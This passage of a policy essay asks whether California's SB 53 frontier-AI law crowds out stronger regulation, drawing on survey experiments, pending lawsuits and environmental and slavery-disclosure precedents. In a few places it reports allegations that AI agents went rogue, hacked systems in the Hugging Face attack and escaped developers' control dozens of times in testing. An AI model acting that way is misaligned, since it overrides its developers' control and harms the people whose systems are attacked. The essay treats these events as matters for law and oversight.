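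Events in the roughly nine months between SB 53's signing and the attack fit the critics' theory better. California's audit bills from that period created auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Illinois, where opponents had no earlier frontier law to point to, required audits. Displacement would explain this difference, but a simpler explanation is that the governors differed. Newsom had rejected mandatory audits before SB 53 existed, and Pritzker was willing to accept them. Three states are too few to separate the effect of a law from the preferences of a governor.

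### Experiments on weak measures and public demand

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling some people about a weak measure and others nothing, then asking both groups about a strong one. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments of this general kind on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Participants considered voluntary programs in which companies limited their own environmental damage. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

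This is uncomfortable for supporters of SB 53, who presented the law as a way to turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field. A law that binds every large developer is close to the condition in which Malhotra and colleagues found the most displacement. But the companies in the experiments had volunteered, and the public may give a company less credit for publishing a document when the law requires it.

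In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether introducing a weak climate policy reduces support for a stronger one. The weak policy would enroll households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. This is a "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. The stronger policy was a tax on carbon emissions. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax.

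Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with climate change without paying much. The effect went away when they disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Support for the nudge did not fall. If AI policy works the same way, critics who keep pointing out how little SB 53 requires may be preventing it from displacing stronger duties, as they fear it will, and a governor who advertises the law as world-leading may be encouraging that displacement.

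The effect may be smaller for AI. Survey respondents would have to pay a carbon tax themselves, which gives them a motive to prefer an easy substitute, whereas only a few rich companies would pay for an audit requirement. Even in climate research, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that focusing on people's own green behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and could increase it, although personal behavior is different from a weak law.

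None of these experiments closely resembles what happened in California. They measured opinions soon after people read about a policy, not what happens to a bill over months of negotiation. They also didn't include an alarming failure after the weak measure, as happened when the Hugging Face attack followed SB 53. The experiments make it plausible that SB 53 lowered demand for stronger rules in its first months, but they tell us little about how long such an effect would last after bad news.

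### Fear of catastrophe and attention to other harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

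Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. So talk of human extinction does not seem to reduce public concern about immediate harms.

That is good evidence about ordinary people's concerns, but Timnit Gebru and other critics were mainly worried about where attention and effort go. A legislator who cares equally about two problems may still have time to write only one bill, and a survey of the public can't rule that out.

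California's record in September 2026 offers some evidence against displacement. Rogue AI agents were in the news all month, and the governor issued his order on catastrophic incidents on September 18. Yet *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on September 10 he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes another group of bills he signed on September 30. Those laws bar employers from relying only on AI when they fire or discipline someone, and require developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.

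Catastrophic-risk talk was expected to draw attention away from these kinds of harm, yet several of the new duties are more concrete than anything in SB 53. The legislature might have passed even more without that distraction, but anyone who argues this now needs to name a bill that was displaced.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe raised concern, which also fits poorly with the reassurance theory's prediction that a law about catastrophe lowers it. SB 53 might do both, because people could take it as a sign that the danger is real and that the state is handling it. A useful experiment would show one group only the definition of catastrophic risk, a second group the definition with SB 53's duties, and a third group the definition with a plain statement of what the law leaves out.

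### Local rules and federal pre-emption

SB 53 excludes some stronger rules, but not many. According to the California Legislature's digest, it bars local rules only if they are specifically about catastrophic risk, so a city can still enforce its general ordinances against an AI company. Few if any California cities seem to have been about to write their own rules on frontier models, so the practical loss is probably small.

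Another clause works against displacement by making SB 53's duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws, so a company cannot treat compliance with SB 53 as permission to ignore those duties. The clause also leaves existing rights and remedies in place. Within a month of signing SB 53, a light disclosure law, Newsom strengthened general liability by signing AB 316, which stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

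Congress could exclude much more, but the campaign for federal pre-emption is older than SB 53's transparency duties. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, before California had passed SB 53, so a weak California law can't have been the pretext for the ban. The Senate dropped the proposal that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created the task force to challenge state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override those that conflict with his policy.

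If weak laws help companies keep out stronger ones, we would expect companies to ask for weak laws that take precedence. OpenAI came close to doing so while SB 53 was pending. Its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to let companies satisfy its rules by following federal or international ones. After signing SB 53, Newsom also wanted state law and any future federal standards to align, provided they kept the "high bar established by SB 53" (ETCentric, *California Enacts an AI Law Focused on Frontier Model Safety*). SB 1047 had set a much higher bar, so by then he was using the weaker law as his standard.

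In September 2026, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. National rules could be stronger than California's or could replace them with something weaker, and the request alone doesn't show which OpenAI wants.

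A draft bill from Anthropic linked catastrophic-risk language to pre-emption more explicitly. Politico published the draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress, on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

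In the Anthropic draft, the idea of catastrophic risk would limit the government as well as companies. A high threshold under SB 53 means companies report less, but in a law that lets officials block releases, it would make them wait until the danger is very large and very close. If Congress also borrowed California's figures, a model likely to cause $900 million in damage and hurt nobody would not meet the threshold. Copying the definition into a stronger law could therefore carry over a weakness that matters less in a disclosure law.

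Stricter proposals have also continued at the federal level. The same week Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would keep the most advanced systems off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing program. It proposed fines of at least $1 million a day, far heavier than SB 53's.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress had still not regulated AI by mid-November 2026. President Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, though he was open to more guardrails. Industry-wide self-policing is much closer to what Malhotra and colleagues tested than California's SB 53 is. If their results carry over, a national voluntary scheme is more likely than SB 53 to displace strong rules.

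Hope for a federal law can also hinder a state one. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets because federal regulation would be better. Two years after the veto, neither SB 1047 nor the federal law Khanna preferred was in force.

### Two lawsuits under older laws

Critics also feared that weak AI rules would shield companies from general law. In November 2026, two lawsuits in San Francisco began to test that fear, because both rely on laws that are not specific to AI.

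Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which goes far beyond anything in SB 1047. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to sue over a violation of another law as an unlawful practice. Swenson reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These accusations closely follow California's definition of a public nuisance.

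To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work they had planned, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case between a medical association and the insurer Aetna. This claim gives at most limited support to the distraction argument. One plaintiff, the Heat Initiative, does campaign for children's safety online, but the groups have a legal reason to emphasize the diversion, and they blame it on the companies' models, not on the wording of any statute.

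The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the phrase "catastrophic risks", but its introduction attributes the idea to the companies. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic made that statement under federal securities law, an older disclosure law that can impose serious liability for misleading investors. For these plaintiffs, that law produced a more useful admission than SB 53 did.

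California sued OpenAI four days later. The Attorney General is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It presents OpenAI as a careless business, a case that a judge can understand without accepting any theory of catastrophic risk.

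The state's investigation also obtained information that SB 53's reporting rules apparently had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had to use subpoenas, and it complains that the company answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. Even so, the state learned of far more incidents than the one that led to the August hearing.

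Neither complaint mentions SB 53 in its caption or introduction. The act could still play a role, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of SB 53 without naming it in the caption. The attorney general's allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies would fit the act well, but the introduction presents this failure mainly as proof that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

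The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework, while the Unfair Competition Law also allows a court to order a company to change its conduct. Its fine looks smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of eighty losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had seen a misleading claim, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

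Public nuisance law can be powerful too, though it is slow. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint that had begun in 2000. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under both nuisance law and a general ban on deceptive practices, accusing it of harming ChatGPT's users. California's lawyers could probably have brought much the same case if SB 53 had never passed.

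Private plaintiffs may eventually get more use out of SB 53 than the state does. California courts have let people sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of statutes they could not enforce directly, unless the legislature barred such suits. SB 53's clause preserving other remedies should help these plaintiffs. A group that could show that a developer violated its framework, and that the group itself suffered a loss, might therefore get an injunction, which would give the framework more force than SB 53's small fine does.

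OpenAI and the other defendants may cite SB 53 as a defense. California courts do not allow an unfair competition claim against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, and conduct that a statute expressly authorizes cannot be a nuisance. These defenses look weak here because SB 53 does not authorize risky testing merely by failing to forbid it. The act's clause on cumulative duties also supports this reading.

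The request to halt all new models is more vulnerable. Judges sometimes refuse to issue broad orders under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to decide complex economic policy. The companies could argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose disclosure, so a court should not impose a ban. If a judge refused an order for that reason, critics would have their first clear case of SB 53 displacing a stronger duty.

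## Earlier laws that began as declarations

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so nobody can know what their wording will lead to over decades. Three American environmental laws and a British law on slavery have longer records. They too announced a serious purpose while requiring little of the companies concerned, at least in the early years. For each law, the useful questions are what lawmakers declared, what channel they created for information or complaints, whether enforceable duties followed and, if so, how long they took and what brought them about.

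### A policy that judges turned into a duty

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. The act begins by declaring a federal policy of maintaining conditions in which people and nature can exist "in productive harmony", but it sets no limit on pollution and forbids no project. In practice, it mainly requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve certain projects. According to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's summary, reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the statement must address a project's significant environmental effects and identify feasible alternatives that could reduce them.

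NEPA doesn't expressly give anyone the right to sue. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, read the law narrowly. Its staff prepared environmental reviews, but its licensing boards did not have to consider them unless someone objected. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland went to court, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the commission. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that courts had to ensure that Congress's purposes were "not lost or misdirected in the vast hallways of the federal bureaucracy." After the ruling, agencies had to weigh environmental effects seriously, and judges could halt projects if the agencies didn't.

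The change took less than 19 months, and Congress did not have to amend the act. Supporters of declaratory language could hardly ask for a better precedent, but the duty was only to study harm, not to avoid it. In 1972 a court used NEPA to halt work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, but only until the builder produced an adequate impact statement the next year. What stopped the nearly finished dam in 1978 was the Endangered Species Act, which flatly forbade federal agencies to destroy the critical habitat of a protected fish. (Congress later exempted the dam.)

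The Supreme Court made this limit explicit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Court said that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. The Forest Service could therefore approve the resort even if it expected the area to lose its entire herd of mule deer, as long as it had followed the required procedure.

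The Court narrowed the act again in May 2025, in a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that courts must now give agencies "substantial" deference when reviewing impact statements. Agencies also do not have to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, such as the wells that would fill the trains. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points to a footnote suggesting that Congress may never have intended courts to review these statements. That would undermine the whole line of cases that began with Calvert Cliffs.

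Schiff and Yates, who welcome the decision, argue that lower courts had turned a purely procedural obligation into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". Their complaint is also evidence that a duty to produce a document can have great force if opponents can sue over the document's quality. But most of that force came from judges, and later judges have reduced it.

Courts would have more trouble doing the same with SB 53. NEPA's duties fall on federal agencies, which people could already sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. SB 53's main duties fall on companies, and members of the public have no direct equivalent of the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit to bring against them.

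### An impossible standard for toxic air

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits for the most dangerous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". As written, it was far stricter than SB 53. According to Graham, once the EPA listed a pollutant as hazardous, it had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to finalize it. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, unless the EPA gave them a waiver of up to two years. Citizens could sue if the EPA missed its deadlines.

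The EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carried some risk. If so, the only limit with an ample margin of safety might be zero, which could close entire industries. Listing a chemical set a deadline for limiting it, so the easiest way to avoid the problem was not to list it.

According to Graham's history, the EPA did little. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford it regulated four pollutants, and it issued final limits for three of those only after an environmental group won a court order. Congress responded in 1977 by giving the EPA a year to decide whether cadmium and some other pollutants were hazardous. The agency never made a formal decision on cadmium. Under President Carter it listed three pollutants but issued no final limits. From March 1981 to the spring of 1983, under President Reagan's first EPA administrator, the agency did not list any pollutants or propose or finalize any limits.

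By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated seven, as Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) report in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. The limits on those seven covered only some of the sources.

John Dwyer, whose theory of symbolic legislation drew on this section, blamed the statute's absolute wording for the EPA's delay. Good evidence supports that explanation. The EPA stalled under presidents of both parties, so hostility to regulation can't fully explain the delay. Wichers and colleagues cite an EPA official who told Congress that the agency had been reluctant to regulate some pollutants because it wasn't sure it could consider the economic consequences.

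But impossible wording does not always stop an agency from acting. Section 109 of the same act, the air quality rule that Giovinazzo defends, is just as impossible to apply literally as section 112. Yet the EPA set standards under section 109 and courts enforced them, which produced a working national program, whereas the agency barely produced a list under section 112. Even so, some 146 million Americans still lived in places that failed at least one of the section 109 standards in 2002.

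The most likely reason is that section 109 lets officials consider cost when they decide how to meet a standard. Under section 112, the limit applied directly to factories, almost at once. Dwyer's explanation therefore seems right about section 112 but too broad as a rule about symbolic laws.

Other causes contributed. GAO's *EPA's Progress in Regulating Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983), testimony from Congress's auditors, blamed shifts in policy and uncertainty about how much scientific evidence the EPA needed. A 1987 court ruling offers a partial test, because the EPA no longer had to aim for zero. It could decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds and then consider cost when adding the margin of safety. If fear of a zero limit had been the only obstacle, regulation should have sped up. The test is limited because the court did not define an acceptable risk and Congress replaced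 the scheme three years later.

The 1990 replacement removed both ways of stalling. Congress listed 189 pollutants itself, so the EPA could no longer stall by listing none. It also told the agency to base its first standards on what technology could achieve, taking cost into account, and to deal with any remaining health risk later. In an industry with 100 existing plants, for example, every plant would have to do at least as well as the average of the best 12.

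Peach, an official from Congress's auditing office, called the new workload a more than twenty-fold increase. The EPA fell behind again, but by July 2002 it had issued final standards for 87 categories of polluter, with 46 still to be done, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. Less absolute language, with a specific list and a practical test, led to many more enforceable limits.

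### Counting pounds of chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on chemical emergencies that also created the Toxics Release Inventory. Certain manufacturing plants had to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, and the EPA had to publish the figures. Under the inventory's rules, a plant could double its emissions as long as it reported them correctly.

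The first figures came out in 1989. *Pollution as News* (1995), a study by James Hamilton, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data first came out. Investors must have learned something new, because figures they already knew would not have moved prices. But *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) later found that the market's reaction varied by industry.

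Reported emissions also fell. The EPA calculated that manufacturers' releases dropped by 46 percent, or about 1.5 billion pounds, over the program's first 12 years. There are several reasons to doubt that a law requiring only paperwork achieved so much.

Factories faced many other rules during those years. Because disclosure and the other rules changed emissions at the same time, a national total cannot show whether disclosure caused the decline. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui examines the common belief that it did, using detailed data on oil refineries and differences between states.

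Another reason is that plants report their own releases and often estimate them. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that when companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show matching ones. Some of the reported decline, though not necessarily all of it, probably didn't happen.

Changes in the rules can also distort the trend. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe how the EPA extended the inventory to more heavily polluting industries in 1998. EPA's *1999 Toxics Release Inventory* puts total releases for 1999 at 7.77 billion pounds, but the original industries accounted for only 30 percent of that. Anyone who compared that total with the early years would have wrongly concluded that releases had increased hugely. The EPA avoided this mistake by counting only manufacturers in its 46 percent figure.

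Finally, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, objects that counting pounds ignores how toxic each chemical is. A plant that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of one 20 times as toxic would report a 90 percent reduction, although the danger had doubled. Companies may be tempted to make such substitutions to improve their numbers.

The inventory's political effect is easier to trace than its effect on emissions. In March 1989, Dean and Burke (1989) of the National Wildlife Federation used the new data to argue that the federal program for toxic air pollutants had been "a total failure". William Reilly, then head of the EPA, said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act." EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites the inventory's estimate that the country emitted more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year. The Senate committee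 that drafted an early version of the new pollutant list took some names from the inventory's list of chemicals.

Officials also used the figures to seek reductions from companies. The EPA negotiated 80 percent cuts in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes a voluntary program in which the agency asked companies to halve their releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 1995. Congress expanded the inventory in 1990 by requiring plants to report how much toxic waste they recycled, burned for energy and treated. EPA (2022) gives 1991 as the first year of this reporting.

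The inventory was only one cause of the 1990 limits. A House committee had approved a bill in 1982 that would have automatically listed 37 pollutants, two years before Bhopal and seven years before anyone saw the inventory's data. President George H. W. Bush also wanted a new clean air law. The data made the old program much harder to defend, but reformers already had an alternative.

This is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of SB 53, because a law that required only disclosure seems to have helped produce stronger duties instead of displacing them. Officials managed this with data that the EPA admitted could not show how much danger a particular plant posed to public health, but that were good enough to rank plants and shame the worst.

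### A slavery statement that could report no action

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act (2015) requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement every financial year on the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. California had passed a similar disclosure law in 2010, but the Ethical Trading Initiative describes the UK as the first country to require such reports.

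The section lets a company comply by stating that it has taken no steps. Lawmakers presumably expected few companies to admit this in public. The act set no fine for failing to publish a statement, so a company that published nothing risked only an injunction, which a government minister would have to seek in the High Court.

Many companies published nothing. An official review in 2019 estimated that over a third of eligible firms were not complying, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*. Businesses and campaigners largely agreed that weak enforcement, a lack of penalties and confusion about what companies had to report caused both the noncompliance and the poor quality of many statements. The center's own monitoring in 2021 put noncompliance at about 40 percent and found that the government had obtained no injunctions.

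These figures measure only whether companies published a statement. A company can publish a fluent statement every year without inspecting any factories, and readers can't easily tell, because each company chooses its own topics and evidence. Readers also can't add up or rank the statements the way they could with pounds of benzene.

Other countries went further. France passed a law in 2017 requiring its largest companies to carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses by their suppliers, and victims can sue a company if its failure to do so harms them. Germany followed in 2021 with a law that allowed heavy fines. The EU adopted its own directive in 2024 but has since delayed and narrowed it. By October 2024 a House of Lords committee had concluded that the UK had "fallen behind", as Norton Rose Fulbright reports. According to Parliament's announcement on WiredGov, international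 best practice had moved from transparency to requiring companies to investigate their supply chains and act on what they find.

The French campaign began before the British act. French legislators introduced their first bill in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The British act may still have helped make the subject respectable for governments. After nine years of statements, the UK still had no general duty to prevent slavery in supply chains.

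That delay fits the crowding-out theory, since ministers could point to an existing "world-leading" law. It also fits a simpler explanation, that successive governments did not want to burden business and would have avoided a stricter law anyway.

### How the four laws compare

| Law | What lawmakers declared | Channel | Enforceable duties that followed | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
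| National Environmental Policy Act (1969) | Harmony between people and nature | Environmental impact statements | Agencies must study harm, but need not avoid it | Under 19 months | A court ruling |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 (1970) | An ample margin of safety | EPA list of hazardous pollutants; citizen suits | Limits on seven pollutants, then a new system covering 189 | 20 years for the new system | Congress lost patience with the EPA |
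| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | The public's right to know | Yearly public figures for each plant | None in the inventory itself, but it helped bring about the 1990 limits | 4 years | Data that exposed a failing program |
| Modern Slavery Act, section 54 (2015) | Action against slavery in supply chains | Yearly company statements | No general duty in the UK by October 2024; stricter laws abroad | More than 9 years in the UK | Not applicable |

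The table can't show how often declarations turn into duties, because these are famous laws and lawyers seldom write about forgotten declarations. The count also depends on how success is defined. Three of the four could count as successes if procedural duties are enough, but only two if the law must limit the harm itself. Those two are not independent, because the same 1990 amendments account for both.

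Even a random sample of four would provide very little evidence of how often such laws eventually lead to strong duties. The chance of finding exactly two that did would be about 26 percent whether the true rate were 30 percent or 70 percent.

The cases are more useful for showing how a declaration can gain force, or fail to. Lawsuits quickly gave NEPA force because the act required agencies to produce a particular document that judges could examine. Under section 112, environmental groups could enforce a deadline only after the EPA had listed a pollutant. Winning a lawsuit also does not guarantee a better rule. Wagner found that public interest groups won virtually all their cases against the EPA's air toxics rules, but that the agency mostly did not issue revised versions of the rules courts had struck down.

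Comparable data probably explains much of the difference between the toxics inventory and the slavery statements. Both relied on publicity, but a journalist could quickly use the inventory to identify a state's worst polluter. SB 53's frameworks are closer to the slavery statements, and its incident reports will not let the public compare companies, because the state will publish only anonymized totals.

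Having a responsible agency helps but is not enough. The British government had the power to seek injunctions and did not use it. The EPA ran both the inventory and section 112, with very different results. The inventory gave it a job it could do every year without closing factories. By that standard, New York's AI office, which can write rules, looks more promising than California's emergency agency.

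The effect of disasters on these laws is hard to predict. Bhopal came 14 years after section 112. Congress responded first with disclosure requirements and did not replace the section until six years after the disaster. In 2020, newspapers reported on exploited garment workers in Leicester factories that supplied the fashion company Boohoo. The scandal embarrassed the company but did not lead Parliament to rewrite section 54. A disaster seems more likely to change the law when reformers have a bill ready and an official is willing to push it, as Kingdon's account of agenda-setting would suggest.

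Strengthening a law also depends on knowing how to write the stronger rule. Congress made progress on toxic air when it replaced a general demand for safety with a requirement that plants match the cleanest ones in their industry. Regulators could similarly require every large AI developer to match the best security or testing its competitors already use. A cleaner factory nearly always does less harm, but matching the best AI developer would not guarantee safety, because even that developer's practices may be inadequate.

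Enforceable duties can be waived or repealed. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt plants from air toxics rules if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*, from an environmental group that opposes the exemptions, reports that no president had used this power before 2025, when President Trump used it seven times. More petrochemical plants received exemptions in July 2026, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress repealed one air toxics rule in 2025 and that the EPA repealed another, on power plants, in 2026. The EPA still publishes annual figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, which has never limited emissions.
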